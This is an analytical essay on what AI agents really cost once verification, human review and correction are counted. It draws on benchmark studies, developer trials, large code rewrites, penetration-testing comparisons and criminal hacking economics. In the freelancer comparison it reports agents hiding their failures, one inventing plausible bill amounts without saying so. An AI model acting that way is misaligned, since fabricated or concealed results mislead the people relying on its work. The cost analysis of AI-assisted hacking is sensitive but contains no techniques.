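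More attempts don't make up for a weak checker. On any one task, an output accepted on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. In the earlier mixture of tasks with success rates of 19% and 1%, outputs accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct, because more of the easy tasks have already been accepted. With f again at 20%, 36% of outputs accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with only about 16% of those accepted on the tenth, after nine rejections. If the buyer retries every task until the checker accepts something, 29% of the final answers are correct, whereas the same policy with a perfect checker would eventually solve every task.

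Stroebl and colleagues demonstrated this ceiling on short programming problems from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. They used each benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which solutions were correct. The weaker models produced more solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Several did this so often that, even with unlimited retries, they could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison.

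So f depends on the model as well as on the checker. This matters because retrying a cheap model is the obvious way to save money. Brown and colleagues found that five cheap attempts could beat one expensive one, but they counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests. A buyer without such tests has to choose among the five attempts, and may choose wrongly.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalised wrong answers. They gave a correct solution a value of 1, subtracted between 0 and 8 for each wrong solution that the checker accepted, and treated attempts as free. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested this way. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. In the running example with f = 20%, accepted outputs include 18 wrong ones for every 10 correct ones, so the buyer loses money even with free attempts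 if a mistake costs more than about 56% of what a correct result is worth.

The size of that penalty depends on the buyer. For a laboratory, a false result may waste months. For a criminal trying exploits on thousands of machines, a failed one may cost almost nothing, and running it on the target shows whether it works. The models in these experiments are old and the problems are small. A current model would pass the hidden tests far more often, but the same arithmetic would apply to any tasks that are still hard for it.

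When a search is for many different results, wrong ones can also make up a growing share of what it newly accepts. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a system that generates candidates, checks them and keeps those that pass. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, a growing share of its genuine outputs repeats old ones, while wrong outputs keep passing at the same rate. The paper calls this the contamination trap. To keep the wrong share of new acceptances constant, the false-positive rate has to fall roughly in proportion to the chance of a new discovery, unless the system also generates fewer wrong candidates.

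Their model also implies that the average cost per discovery rises as more are found. If the chance of hitting the j-th most accessible discovery falls off as j^(−α), with α greater than 1, the cost of D distinct discoveries grows as D^α. With α = 2, finding twice as many flaws costs four times as much, so the average cost per flaw doubles. A second thousand runs on OpenBSD should therefore cost more per finding than the $270 to $540 of the first thousand. The theorem doesn't supply a value of α for software flaws, so it can't be used to calculate how much more.

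### How much to spend on each attempt

Whoever runs an agent decides how long to let it work, which affects the cost of each attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied that decision at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The limits were 5 to 30 million tokens per run, far more than evaluators usually allow for most of these benchmarks. The models could submit any number of answers.

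Each model made five runs at each task under each of two conditions. In one condition, the model learned after every submission whether the answer was correct, and the run ended with the first correct answer. In the other, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. The feedback amounts to a perfect checker, free of charge, inside the run. The team reports how much success rose between the usual token limit and its own, averaged over the models and both conditions:

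| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

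The gains varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, where the study used only 12 problems, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's data from two cyber tests, which had limits of 50 and 100 million tokens and always gave feedback. All ten models were still improving at the limit on a set of 71 hacking exercises, as were three of five on a simulated attack with 32 steps. For the models still improving, the success rate on either test is therefore a lower bound on what they could do with more money.

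Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions raised success by 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. Even the figures without feedback are generous, because the team counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. Counting only the first or only the last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A buyer who has no way to check the answers pays for every submission but cannot reliably pick out the best one.

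A cost measured at one budget can mislead in either direction. If every attempt spends its full allowance, raising the allowance from $4 to $20 lowers the cost per success only if the success rate rises more than fivefold. On a hard task, the rate might rise from 1% to 10%, which would cut the cost per success from $400 to $200. A test that stopped at $4 would then make the agent look twice as expensive as it needs to be, and if no attempt succeeded within $4, the cost would look infinite.

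On another task, the same change might raise the success rate only from 10% to 20%. The cost per success then rises from $40 to $100, and each additional success costs $160, more than the person charges. Someone who measured $40 at the small budget and assumed that further successes would cost the same would underestimate their cost by a factor of four.

FrontierMath looks more like this second task. The limit went up tenfold, while the average success rate rose from roughly 51% to 63%. If every run had used its full allowance, the cost per success would have gone up about eightfold. The real increase must have been much smaller, because few runs used that much. Among runs without feedback, 94% ended when the model kept repeating an answer. McFadyen and colleagues report tokens, not dollars, and they leave out the tokens used by the model that graded answers on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.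 Their figures therefore aren't enough to calculate what an extra success cost, but they do show that models given a higher limit can solve problems that would have counted as failures under a low one.

The same money can also pay for several short attempts instead of one long one. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens between ten independent runs, and counting a success if any of them succeeded, raised average scores on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam the score rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, where models work with tools over many steps, the gain was between 3 and 6 points and appeared only near the token limit, because short runs often end before making much progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. For such models, the cost per success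 may be higher with many short runs than with fewer, longer runs on the same budget.

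## Counting the time people spend supervising and correcting agents

The $40 per correct result in the running example covers only the agent. Somebody still has to give the agent its task and decide what to do with the results. If that takes the $100-an-hour person more than 36 minutes per correct result, the agent has no cost advantage.

This oversight time has five parts. People set the agent up by writing instructions, arranging access and building tests to check the work. They may watch it run, as staff do when researchers try agents on live networks. They review the outputs that pass the automatic checks, and they fix the ones that are wrong. Finally, someone deals with the damage from errors that nobody caught, and this is often someone other than the person who saved time by using the agent.

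A benchmark's cost per attempt normally includes none of the five. The benchmark's builders have already written the instructions and tests, and nobody uses the outputs afterward, so errors don't need repair and cause no damage.

Setup costs are also spread across results, while the cost of watching the agent recurs with every attempt, including failures. A buyer pays for setup once, so $1,000 of preparation adds $100 to each of ten results but only $1 to each of a thousand. One minute of watching costs $1.67, so if each correct result takes ten attempts, a minute per attempt adds about $17 to its cost.

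### Adding review to the formula

Let a be the share of attempts that the automatic checker accepts, and v the cost of having a person review one accepted output. An average attempt then costs c for the agent plus a × v for the reviewer. Since only a share p of attempts is correct,

cost per correct result = (c + a × v) / p

If a review in the running example takes 18 minutes, it costs $30. The weak checker from earlier, which passes every correct output and 20% of wrong ones, accepts 28% of attempts. The cost per correct result is ($4 + 0.28 × $30) / 0.1 = $124, which makes the person cheaper than the agent.

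| Who checks | Human reviews per correct result | Cost per correct result | Cost if the agent were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | $40 | $0 |
| Perfect automatic checker, then a person | 1 | $70 | $30 |
| Weak automatic checker, then a person | 2.8 | $124 | $84 |
| A person, on every attempt | 10 | $340 | $300 |

The agent and the task are the same in every row, so whether the agent costs less than the person's $100 depends only on who checks its outputs and how many of them an automatic checker rejects first. As before, the $40 in the top row assumes that picking out the correct outputs costs nothing.

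The formula assumes that the reviewer throws wrong outputs away, but reviewers often fix the mistakes they find, so it can overstate the cost of agents. If the reviewer repairs each wrong output for $50, every accepted output is correct, and the cost per correct result falls from $124 to about $76. The agent stays cheaper than the person as long as a repair costs less than about $87, so even fairly poor drafts can be useful if they are quicker to fix than to replace.

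It also assumes that reviewers catch every error, which they don't. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculated how missed errors affected the time saved in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task, which a study that measured only time would have reported as a 30% saving. But they also made about 25 more errors per hundred tasks, so GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of work.

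### GDPval: expert review and rework

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to include review in a cost comparison. It collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing legal documents and sales forecasts, and had experts compare models' work with another expert's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks in the cost analysis, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to complete a task, worth $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes, worth $86.

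They then calculated the savings in three ways. The raw ratio divides the expert's time or cost by the model's. In "try once", an expert reviews one output and does the task from scratch if the output is no better than an expert's own. In "keep trying", the expert reviews each output and asks for another until one is good enough.

| Model | Judged better than the expert | Raw speed | Try once | Keep trying | Raw cost | Try once | Keep trying |
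|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

When the time people spend supervising and correcting the model is counted, GPT-5's cost advantage falls from 474-fold to between 1.18-fold and 1.63-fold, and its speed advantage falls from 90-fold to between 1.12-fold and 1.39-fold. GPT-4o has the largest advantage of any model compared before that time is counted, but an expert who used it would have lost both time and money.

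"Keep trying" is the review formula with a = 1, because the expert looks at every output. GPT-5's output costs about 76 cents, so a good result costs ($0.76 + $86) / 0.39, or about $222, compared with $361 for the expert to do the task. Review accounts for 99% of the $222, so halving the price of tokens would save about a dollar.

These figures probably understate how much time and money the models save. An expert doesn't need to redo work merely because another expert could have done it better. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5 outputs that had lost, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only that share, trying GPT-5 once would make the work roughly 2.2 times faster and 2.4 times cheaper. The review time may also be too long, since it comes from graders who were comparing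 work for a study.

Two other omissions favour the models. The prompts supplied all the context, which somebody in an office would have to gather and write down. GPT-5 did worse when the team cut the prompts to 42% of their length. The calculation also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, although the experts rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic.

Better models can't remove the review time. Lijo points out that even if every output were perfect, an expert who spends 109 minutes reviewing each one could be at most about 3.6 times faster than an expert working alone. By the same reasoning, the cost could fall by at most a factor of about 4.2. Current models are much stronger than GPT-5 and should come closer to those limits, but experts would have to review faster or leave some outputs unreviewed to exceed them.

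### Code that passes its tests

Software is easier to check automatically than most office work because programmers write tests. METR (2026) examined how much human review those tests can replace. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

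Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for that, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the problem, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

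In the formula, a/p is about 2. Each acceptable patch takes two reviews and twice the tokens that the test results alone indicate. Without the adjustment, an acceptable patch takes two to three reviews, compared with about one and a half for the human patches.

METR does not present this as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one try and never saw the reviewers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch and resubmit it. If a comment or two is enough to fix most rejected patches, the extra cost is small. But scores also fell by roughly half when METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that many rejected patches needed more than a comment or two. Newer models may well do better.

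Tests written to validate one particular change can also reject other valid solutions, as OpenAI noted in an analysis of flawed coding benchmarks. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers checked 27 issues for it and found it in one.

### Timing developers at work

A direct way to measure oversight is to time people doing their jobs with and without AI. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. The measured time for tasks done with AI included writing prompts, waiting for the model and correcting its output.

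Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). At a fixed wage, the extra time made the work more expensive, even before counting the cost of tokens. The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust estimates of oversight time that aren't based on measurement.

Lijo reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 24% instead of 19% by comparing total hours, which gives long tasks more weight. Developers also spent longer fixing their work after a colleague had reviewed it (14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without), though that difference could be due to chance. Despite the average slowdown, the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. The range is wide because each task was done either with AI or without it, so the two times can't be compared for the same task.

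That result is now old, and a second trial began in August 2025. In an update on that trial, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first study and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include no change. If the 18% figure is right, the work still took 82% of the human hours, so it could not have been more than 18% cheaper even with free tokens.

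METR thinks the true gain was larger than the trial measured. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some stayed out of the trial, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't say how long the first task had taken. The same problem affects any estimate of time spent watching agents, because an hour in which an agent runs may take an hour of a person's attention or almost none.

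Because its trial had run into problems, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They reported a median threefold speed-up, but a smaller median increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question (METR, 2026). METR expected this gap because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard of little importance to the project. Counting the full price of having a person do such a job as a saving exaggerates the benefit, because no one would have paid it.

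Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. The survey is better evidence that there has been a change since early 2025 than of how large the change is.

### Two large rewrites and their bills

Two projects from 2026 seem very different from these trials. In May, Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) put the cost at about $165,000 and the time at 11 days, and estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model the agents used.

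The $165,000 is the list price of the tokens used before the new code was merged, and it includes no human time. Sumner spent about three hours discussing the translation rules with the model before coding began. For most of the 11 days, he monitored the agents, read their outputs and changed their instructions when something went wrong. He also read "a lot of the code" alongside the original. The merge was followed by 19 known regressions (things that had stopped working) and 11 rounds of automated security review, whose findings had to be addressed.

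Sumner doesn't give his hours, but even a high estimate adds little to the cost. If he worked 16 hours a day for 11 days, his time would cost $17,600 at the running example's $100 an hour, about a tenth of the token bill. Three engineers working 2,000 hours each over a year would cost $600,000 at the same rate. If the estimate of three engineers is sound, using agents was cheaper unless the project also took more than 4,000 hours of unreported human time.

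The translation needed so little human time because Bun already had an unusually good test suite. The suite makes over a million individual checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so it could test the translation without being rewritten. The old program also specified exactly what the new one should do. People had built the tests and the old program over the previous five years, and the bill doesn't include that work. A team starting a new product would have to build its own tests and decide what the product should do.

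GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent was a similar job. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists both rewrites among several by large companies, as a sign that AI has changed the economics of software. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, added in 128 separate sets of changes with automated tests and human review.

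The $120,000 again covers only the AI. One engineer working full time for 14.5 weeks at $100 an hour would add $58,000, about half the AI cost, not counting the reviewers' time. Human time was therefore probably a much larger share of the cost than at Bun.

These totals depend heavily on how thoroughly people read the code. Assuming a reviewer reads 500 lines an hour, reading GitHub's new code once would take 1,600 hours and cost $160,000. Bun's million added lines would take about 2,000 hours and cost $200,000. In both cases a full human reading would have cost more than the tokens, and Bun's total was low only because no such reading took place.

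Neither company would have hired people to do the same job. Sumner writes that the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing its bugs. Toub (2026) opens GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, by saying that such a rewrite "wasn't affordable before agents". Both rewrites are newly possible work, and the price of having people do it is mainly useful for explaining why nobody had done it before.

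### Whether review sets a floor under the cost

If a person has to review every accepted output, the cost of one review is a floor on the cost of a correct result, even if token prices fall so far that the agent is free. In the running example, the floor is $30 with a perfect automatic checker and $84 with the weak one. Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that a new tool can't speed up limits the speed of the whole job.

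The reply is that the reviewer doesn't have to be a person. At Bun, two agents reviewed each change written by a third, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. They caught serious memory errors in code that looked plausible. When the agents kept making the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. If an agent could do the $30 review equally well for $2, the cost in the running example would fall from $124 to about $46.

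OpenAI has described a product built this way from the start. Over five months, three engineers directing agents merged about 1,500 sets of changes, or 3.5 per engineer per day. In an eight-hour day, that is at most about 2 hours 20 minutes of an engineer's time per set, including planning and all other work. The rate rose during the project, which makes a fixed amount of human review per change unlikely, though a merge count doesn't measure how many errors got through.

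Lijo's own model shows when a sensible reviewer would stop checking. Checking is worthwhile only while the error rate is above

average time to find an error / (time lost if it escapes − time to repair it now)

If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 10 hours to deal with later, review saves time only when the error rate is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, each tenfold fall in the error rate saves about 12 minutes of checking. Below it, reviewing takes more time than dealing with the errors later, so review time no longer sets a floor.

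To show with 95% confidence that an agent is below this threshold, someone has to check 352 outputs of the same kind and find no errors. At $30 each, that costs about $10,600. This adds about a dollar per output if the agent goes on to produce ten thousand more, but if the job comes up only fifty times, the checks cost more than the person would charge to do all fifty. The buyer would presumably have to repeat the checks for a new model or a different kind of task.

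Agents that review other agents' work can also check too little. Lijo had a Claude model review short financial briefs, each with nine figures it could look up in the companies' filings. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. When the reviewer had the true error rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. The reviewer was capable enough to correct every wrong figure it looked up, but it needed somebody to supply a good estimate of how much checking the work required.

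The experiment used one reviewer model and one kind of document, so the percentages won't carry over to other work. Together with the two rewrites, though, it suggests that the floor applies only to some work. Where tests or other agents can determine whether work is correct, the human time needed is starting to depend on the number of projects instead of the number of outputs, so a large project can need little of it per output. The floor remains where only a person can judge the result and a mistake is expensive, as in much of GDPval.

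### Attackers who skip the review

Attackers seem well placed to avoid the minimum cost that human supervision adds to each task. They have no maintainers to satisfy, so the complaints about code style and conventions that METR's study describes don't matter to them. They can also try an output without reviewing it and see whether it works.

Whether that pays depends on what a wrong output costs them. Call this cost d. With the weak checker and no review, each correct result comes with 1.8 wrong ones, so

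cost per correct result = $40 + 1.8 × d

An attacker who loses nothing when an output fails has a d close to zero and pays about $40, so the floor no longer applies to them. The agent stays cheaper than the person, who costs $100, until a wrong output costs about $33.

Anyone with something to lose can easily exceed that limit. Suppose a group values its access to one company's network at $50,000, and each wrong output has a 1% chance of alerting the defenders and ending that access. Then d is $500, and the cost per correct result is $940. Reviewing every output before using it lowers that to $124, and having a person do the task instead costs $100. Attackers with a particular, well-defended target therefore face much the same review costs as a legitimate business.

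Defenders have less choice about checking an agent's work, because they can't put an untested repair into software that other people rely on. Anthropic's team, for example, paid experts to check its findings before reporting them. If finding flaws becomes cheaper by the same amount for both sides, a careless attacker may therefore save a larger share of the total cost than a defender, at least until automatic checks of repairs are good enough to trust.

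Attackers without expert skills may have to skip review. A novice can often see whether an attack worked, but can't check it beforehand or repair one that nearly works. The $76 figure doesn't apply to them, because it relied on a person fixing the agent's mistakes. They have to keep paying for attempts until one succeeds without help, and they have no one to do the tasks the agent never completes.

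## What the human alternative costs

In the running example, a person does the task in an hour for $100. That single figure combines three quantities:

human cost per correct result = (cost of an hour × hours per attempt) / success rate

The example sets the person's success rate to 100%, as Erol and colleagues did for their experts. The person's result must also be as good as the agent's for the two prices to be comparable.

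Researchers rarely measure every part of the human cost. They tend to price an hour of work at a national average salary or a round number, such as the $50 in the 2024 hacking papers. They often guess the number of hours, and when they do time people, they usually time contractors who have never seen the code or the network before. These shortcuts can bias the estimate either way. Using a salary leaves out benefits, holidays and idle time, which makes people look cheaper, while timing newcomers makes them look more expensive.

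### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared agents with ten penetration testers, who break into organisations' systems with permission and report the weaknesses. The agents and testers worked on the same live university network of about 8,000 machines, and each tester had about ten hours. The team also built its own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

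ARTEMIS ran once in each of two configurations. One used GPT-5 throughout. The other, a mixed configuration, rotated several companies' models as supervisor and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Valid findings earned points for severity and technical difficulty, and no points were deducted for false findings. The mixed configuration scored 95.2, behind only the best professional, who scored 111.4. The GPT-5 configuration scored 53.2, ahead of five of the ten professionals.

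According to the paper's abstract, certain ARTEMIS variants cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 configuration, which beat five of the ten professionals and had 55% of its submissions accepted (6 of 11). The configuration that came second beat nine of the professionals and had 82% accepted (9 of 11), but it cost $59 an hour, a dollar less than the assumed human rate.

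The $60 an hour comes from dividing an average US salary of $125,034 by 2,080 working hours, but the participants received a flat $2,000, or about $200 an hour. They may well have been better than average, since seven of them had discovered publicly catalogued software flaws.

The agents' cost can also be counted in two ways. Their bills, $291 and $944, covered 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues scored only the first ten to match the professionals. In the table, the lower figure for each agent covers ten hours, assuming even spending, and the higher figure is the whole bill. For the professionals, the lower figure is ten hours at $60 an hour, and the higher figure is the $2,000 fee.

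| Who did the work | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding, lower | Cost per valid finding, higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | $30 | $49 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | $66 | $105 |
| Two most productive professionals | 13 each | $46 | $154 |
| Average of all ten professionals | 6.9 | $87 | $290 |
| Two least productive professionals | 3 each | $200 | $667 |

At the $2,000 fee, both agents cost less than every professional, even if we count all 16 hours of agent spending. At $60 an hour, the ranking depends on how many hours of agent spending we count. If we count ten, the GPT-5 configuration is the cheapest of all and the mixed configuration costs less than the average professional. If we count all 16, the two most productive professionals are the cheapest and the mixed configuration costs more than the average professional.

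The break-even wage, at which the average professional and the agent cost the same per valid finding, may be a more useful comparison. The professionals made 0.69 valid findings an hour, so this wage is 0.69 times the agent's cost per finding, or $21 to $34 an hour for the GPT-5 configuration and $45 to $72 for the mixed one. Above that wage, the agent is cheaper if the findings are equally good.

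By the paper's severity ratings, the mixed configuration made five critical findings, the GPT-5 configuration made two, and the ten professionals made about 27 in total. A critical finding therefore cost $118 to $189 with the mixed configuration and $91 to $146 with GPT-5, compared with roughly $225 for the average professional at $60 an hour. The agents would look better to a client who mainly cares about the worst flaws than to one who counts all findings.

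These figures exclude pay for the staff who watched the agents at all times and could stop them. Even at $20 an hour, 16 hours of watching would have cost $320, more than the GPT-5 configuration's entire bill.

The sample is also very small. If findings turn up at random, nine in one run is consistent with a long-run average of about 4 to 17, which puts the mixed configuration's cost per finding between $35 and $143 over ten hours. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, since most last one to two weeks. The professionals submitted findings throughout their time, so a longer test might have raised or lowered their cost per finding. The top scorer had studied the network from outside before the timed period began, so $46 is too low for that person.

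### An hour of an agent's time

Cost per hour is a poor measure for agents because the amount of work an agent does in an hour isn't fixed. ARTEMIS had 2.8 sub-agents working at once on average, and eight at its peak. Twice as many sub-agents would roughly double the hourly cost, but if they found flaws twice as fast, each finding would cost the same. OpenAI's Codex, another scaffold in the study, stopped after less than 20 minutes with four valid findings. Even at an hourly rate far above $60, its cost per finding could have been lower than anyone else's, but Lin and colleagues don't report what it cost to run.

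Annual figures have the same problem. The paper converts the agents' costs into $37,876 and $122,720 a year by assuming a 40-hour week, but agents can run for more hours than that.

Pricing by the task avoids this difficulty but doesn't solve the problem of quality. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with 48 freelancers from Upwork on 16 office tasks, such as matching invoices, writing a job description and designing a web page. Three people did each task, at an average price of $24.79. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 a task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper presents as savings of 96% and 90%.

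Those savings come from comparing finished work with work that was often wrong or incomplete. Programs checked each task at several points, and the success rates below are based on those checks.

| Worker | Cost per task | Success rate | Cost divided by success rate | Cost if a person redoes the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | $24.79 | 84.6% | $29.30 | |
| Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | $2.39 | 50.3% | $4.75 | $14.71 |
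| Agent with GPT-4o | $0.94 | 34.5% | $2.72 | $17.18 |

Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate reduces the cost advantage from 26-fold to 11-fold for the GPT-4o agent, and from 10-fold to 6-fold for the Claude agent. But the scoring gives credit for partial progress, which doesn't add up to finished tasks. If the success rates are taken as shares of whole tasks and a freelancer does each failed task for $24.79, as in the last column, the savings are 41% with Claude and 31% with GPT-4o. Claude, the more successful agent, is then cheaper overall, although it costs two and a half times as much per attempt.

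Even these savings hold only if somebody can spot the failures for free. Wang and colleagues found agents hiding their failures. One that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without comment. A buyer would have to check the numbers against the bills, which is a good part of the original job.

The results also differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. On writing, the Claude agent scored 91.7%, close to the freelancers' 94.4%, though there were only two writing tasks. On engineering, it scored 41.7%, compared with the freelancers' 91.7%. The models are old, and current ones would do much better, which would bring the true savings closer to the advertised ones.

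The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their recorded workflows involved AI. So the $24.79 is already the price of people who sometimes use AI. If better models make such people faster, competition should push their prices down, and the human cost will fall along with the agent's.

### Whose wage?

A US salary is the right comparison for a US company choosing between an agent and a new employee. In arguments about attacks, the agent would do the work of other people, many of whom earn much less.

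Criminal groups advertise jobs, which gives some evidence of what they pay. Kaspersky's *Dark web attracts laid-off workers, teenagers, and elite talent* (2025) drew on 2,225 job posts and résumés from underground forums between 2023 and mid-2025. Average salary expectations were $4,000 a month for penetration testers, over $5,000 for reverse engineers, who take software apart to see how it works, and $2,000 for developers. These are the amounts people asked for or offered, and actual pay may differ.

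Leaked records from Conti, once among the largest ransomware groups, give lower figures. Most of its employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month (Krebs on Security, 2022). Many hackers at i-Soon, a Chinese contractor that hacked for state agencies, appear to have earned about $1,000 a month, according to CPO Magazine. The agencies' own officers may earn more or less.

The next table converts these wages to hourly rates, assuming full-time work, and applies them to the running example, where a correct result costs $40 from the agent and takes a person an hour. The cost ratio is the agent's cost divided by the person's, so the agent is more expensive when the ratio is above 1.

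| Person | Pay | Per hour | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS participant | $2,000 for about ten hours | $200 | 0.2 |
| Average US penetration tester | $125,034 a year | $60 | 0.7 |
| Penetration tester on criminal forums | $4,000 a month | $23 | 1.7 |
| Typical Conti employee | $1,000–2,000 a month | $6–12 | 3.5–6.9 |
| i-Soon hacker | about $1,000 a month | $6 | 6.9 |

The same agent costs less than the first two people and more than the other three. The ARTEMIS results show a similar pattern. A criminal tester who earned $23 an hour and matched the study's professionals would cost $33 per valid finding, which is about what the GPT-5 configuration cost and half of the lower figure for the mixed configuration.

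Agents may still save organised criminals money. A low-paid worker may need several hours for what an expert does in one. i-Soon's clients often complained that they weren't getting what they had paid for, and Conti struggled to keep enough programmers and testers. Employees can also leak information, as a disgruntled one seems to have done at i-Soon, and wage figures don't include that risk. (An agent rented from a commercial provider carries a similar risk, because the provider may keep records.) But a US salary is the wrong figure for estimating how much a ransomware group would save, and the resulting estimate may be off by a factor of ten.

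Multiplying hours by a wage doesn't give the cost of a task for people who lack the skills to do it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which novices and more technical users attempted hacking exercises with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Even with eight hours, they found the harder exercises very difficult, so the calculation would give a price for a result that many of them couldn't produce. RAND adds that users with no cyber expertise can now solve all of those exercises with agents.

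### Paying for results instead of hours

Much criminal and state hacking is paid by the result. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) uses the Conti leak to study the ransomware group as a business. In operations like Conti's, salaried staff typically build and maintain the software, while affiliates break into victims' networks for a share of the ransom. Conti split the payments to 17 of its known ransom addresses in fixed proportions as soon as a victim paid. It most often kept 20%, presumably leaving 80% for the affiliate.

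Under such a deal, the group pays nothing when an affiliate fails. Replacing affiliates with agents would save the group a large share of each ransom, but it would then pay for every failed attempt. An affiliate who uses an agent, however, saves only the value of their own time.

Salaries were a smaller expense. Gray and colleagues identified $21.9 million in salary payments and $104.4 million in income for Conti and its predecessor. Both totals are incomplete, but if they are incomplete to a similar degree, replacing all the salaried staff with AI agents that cost nothing would have saved about a fifth of income.

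i-Soon sold results to the state while paying its own staff wages. It charged Chinese security agencies between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked, according to the US Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged*. The lowest of those prices equals ten months of a $1,000 wage. Since the agencies paid per success, the price presumably also had to cover failed attempts, management and profit.

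Suppose an agent could get into such an inbox for $5,000, including the cost of failed attempts and supervision. An agency that had been paying $10,000 would halve its cost, but i-Soon would save on wages only if its staff needed more than five months of work per inbox. "The human cost" of the same result would be $10,000 for the agency and a few months' wages for i-Soon.

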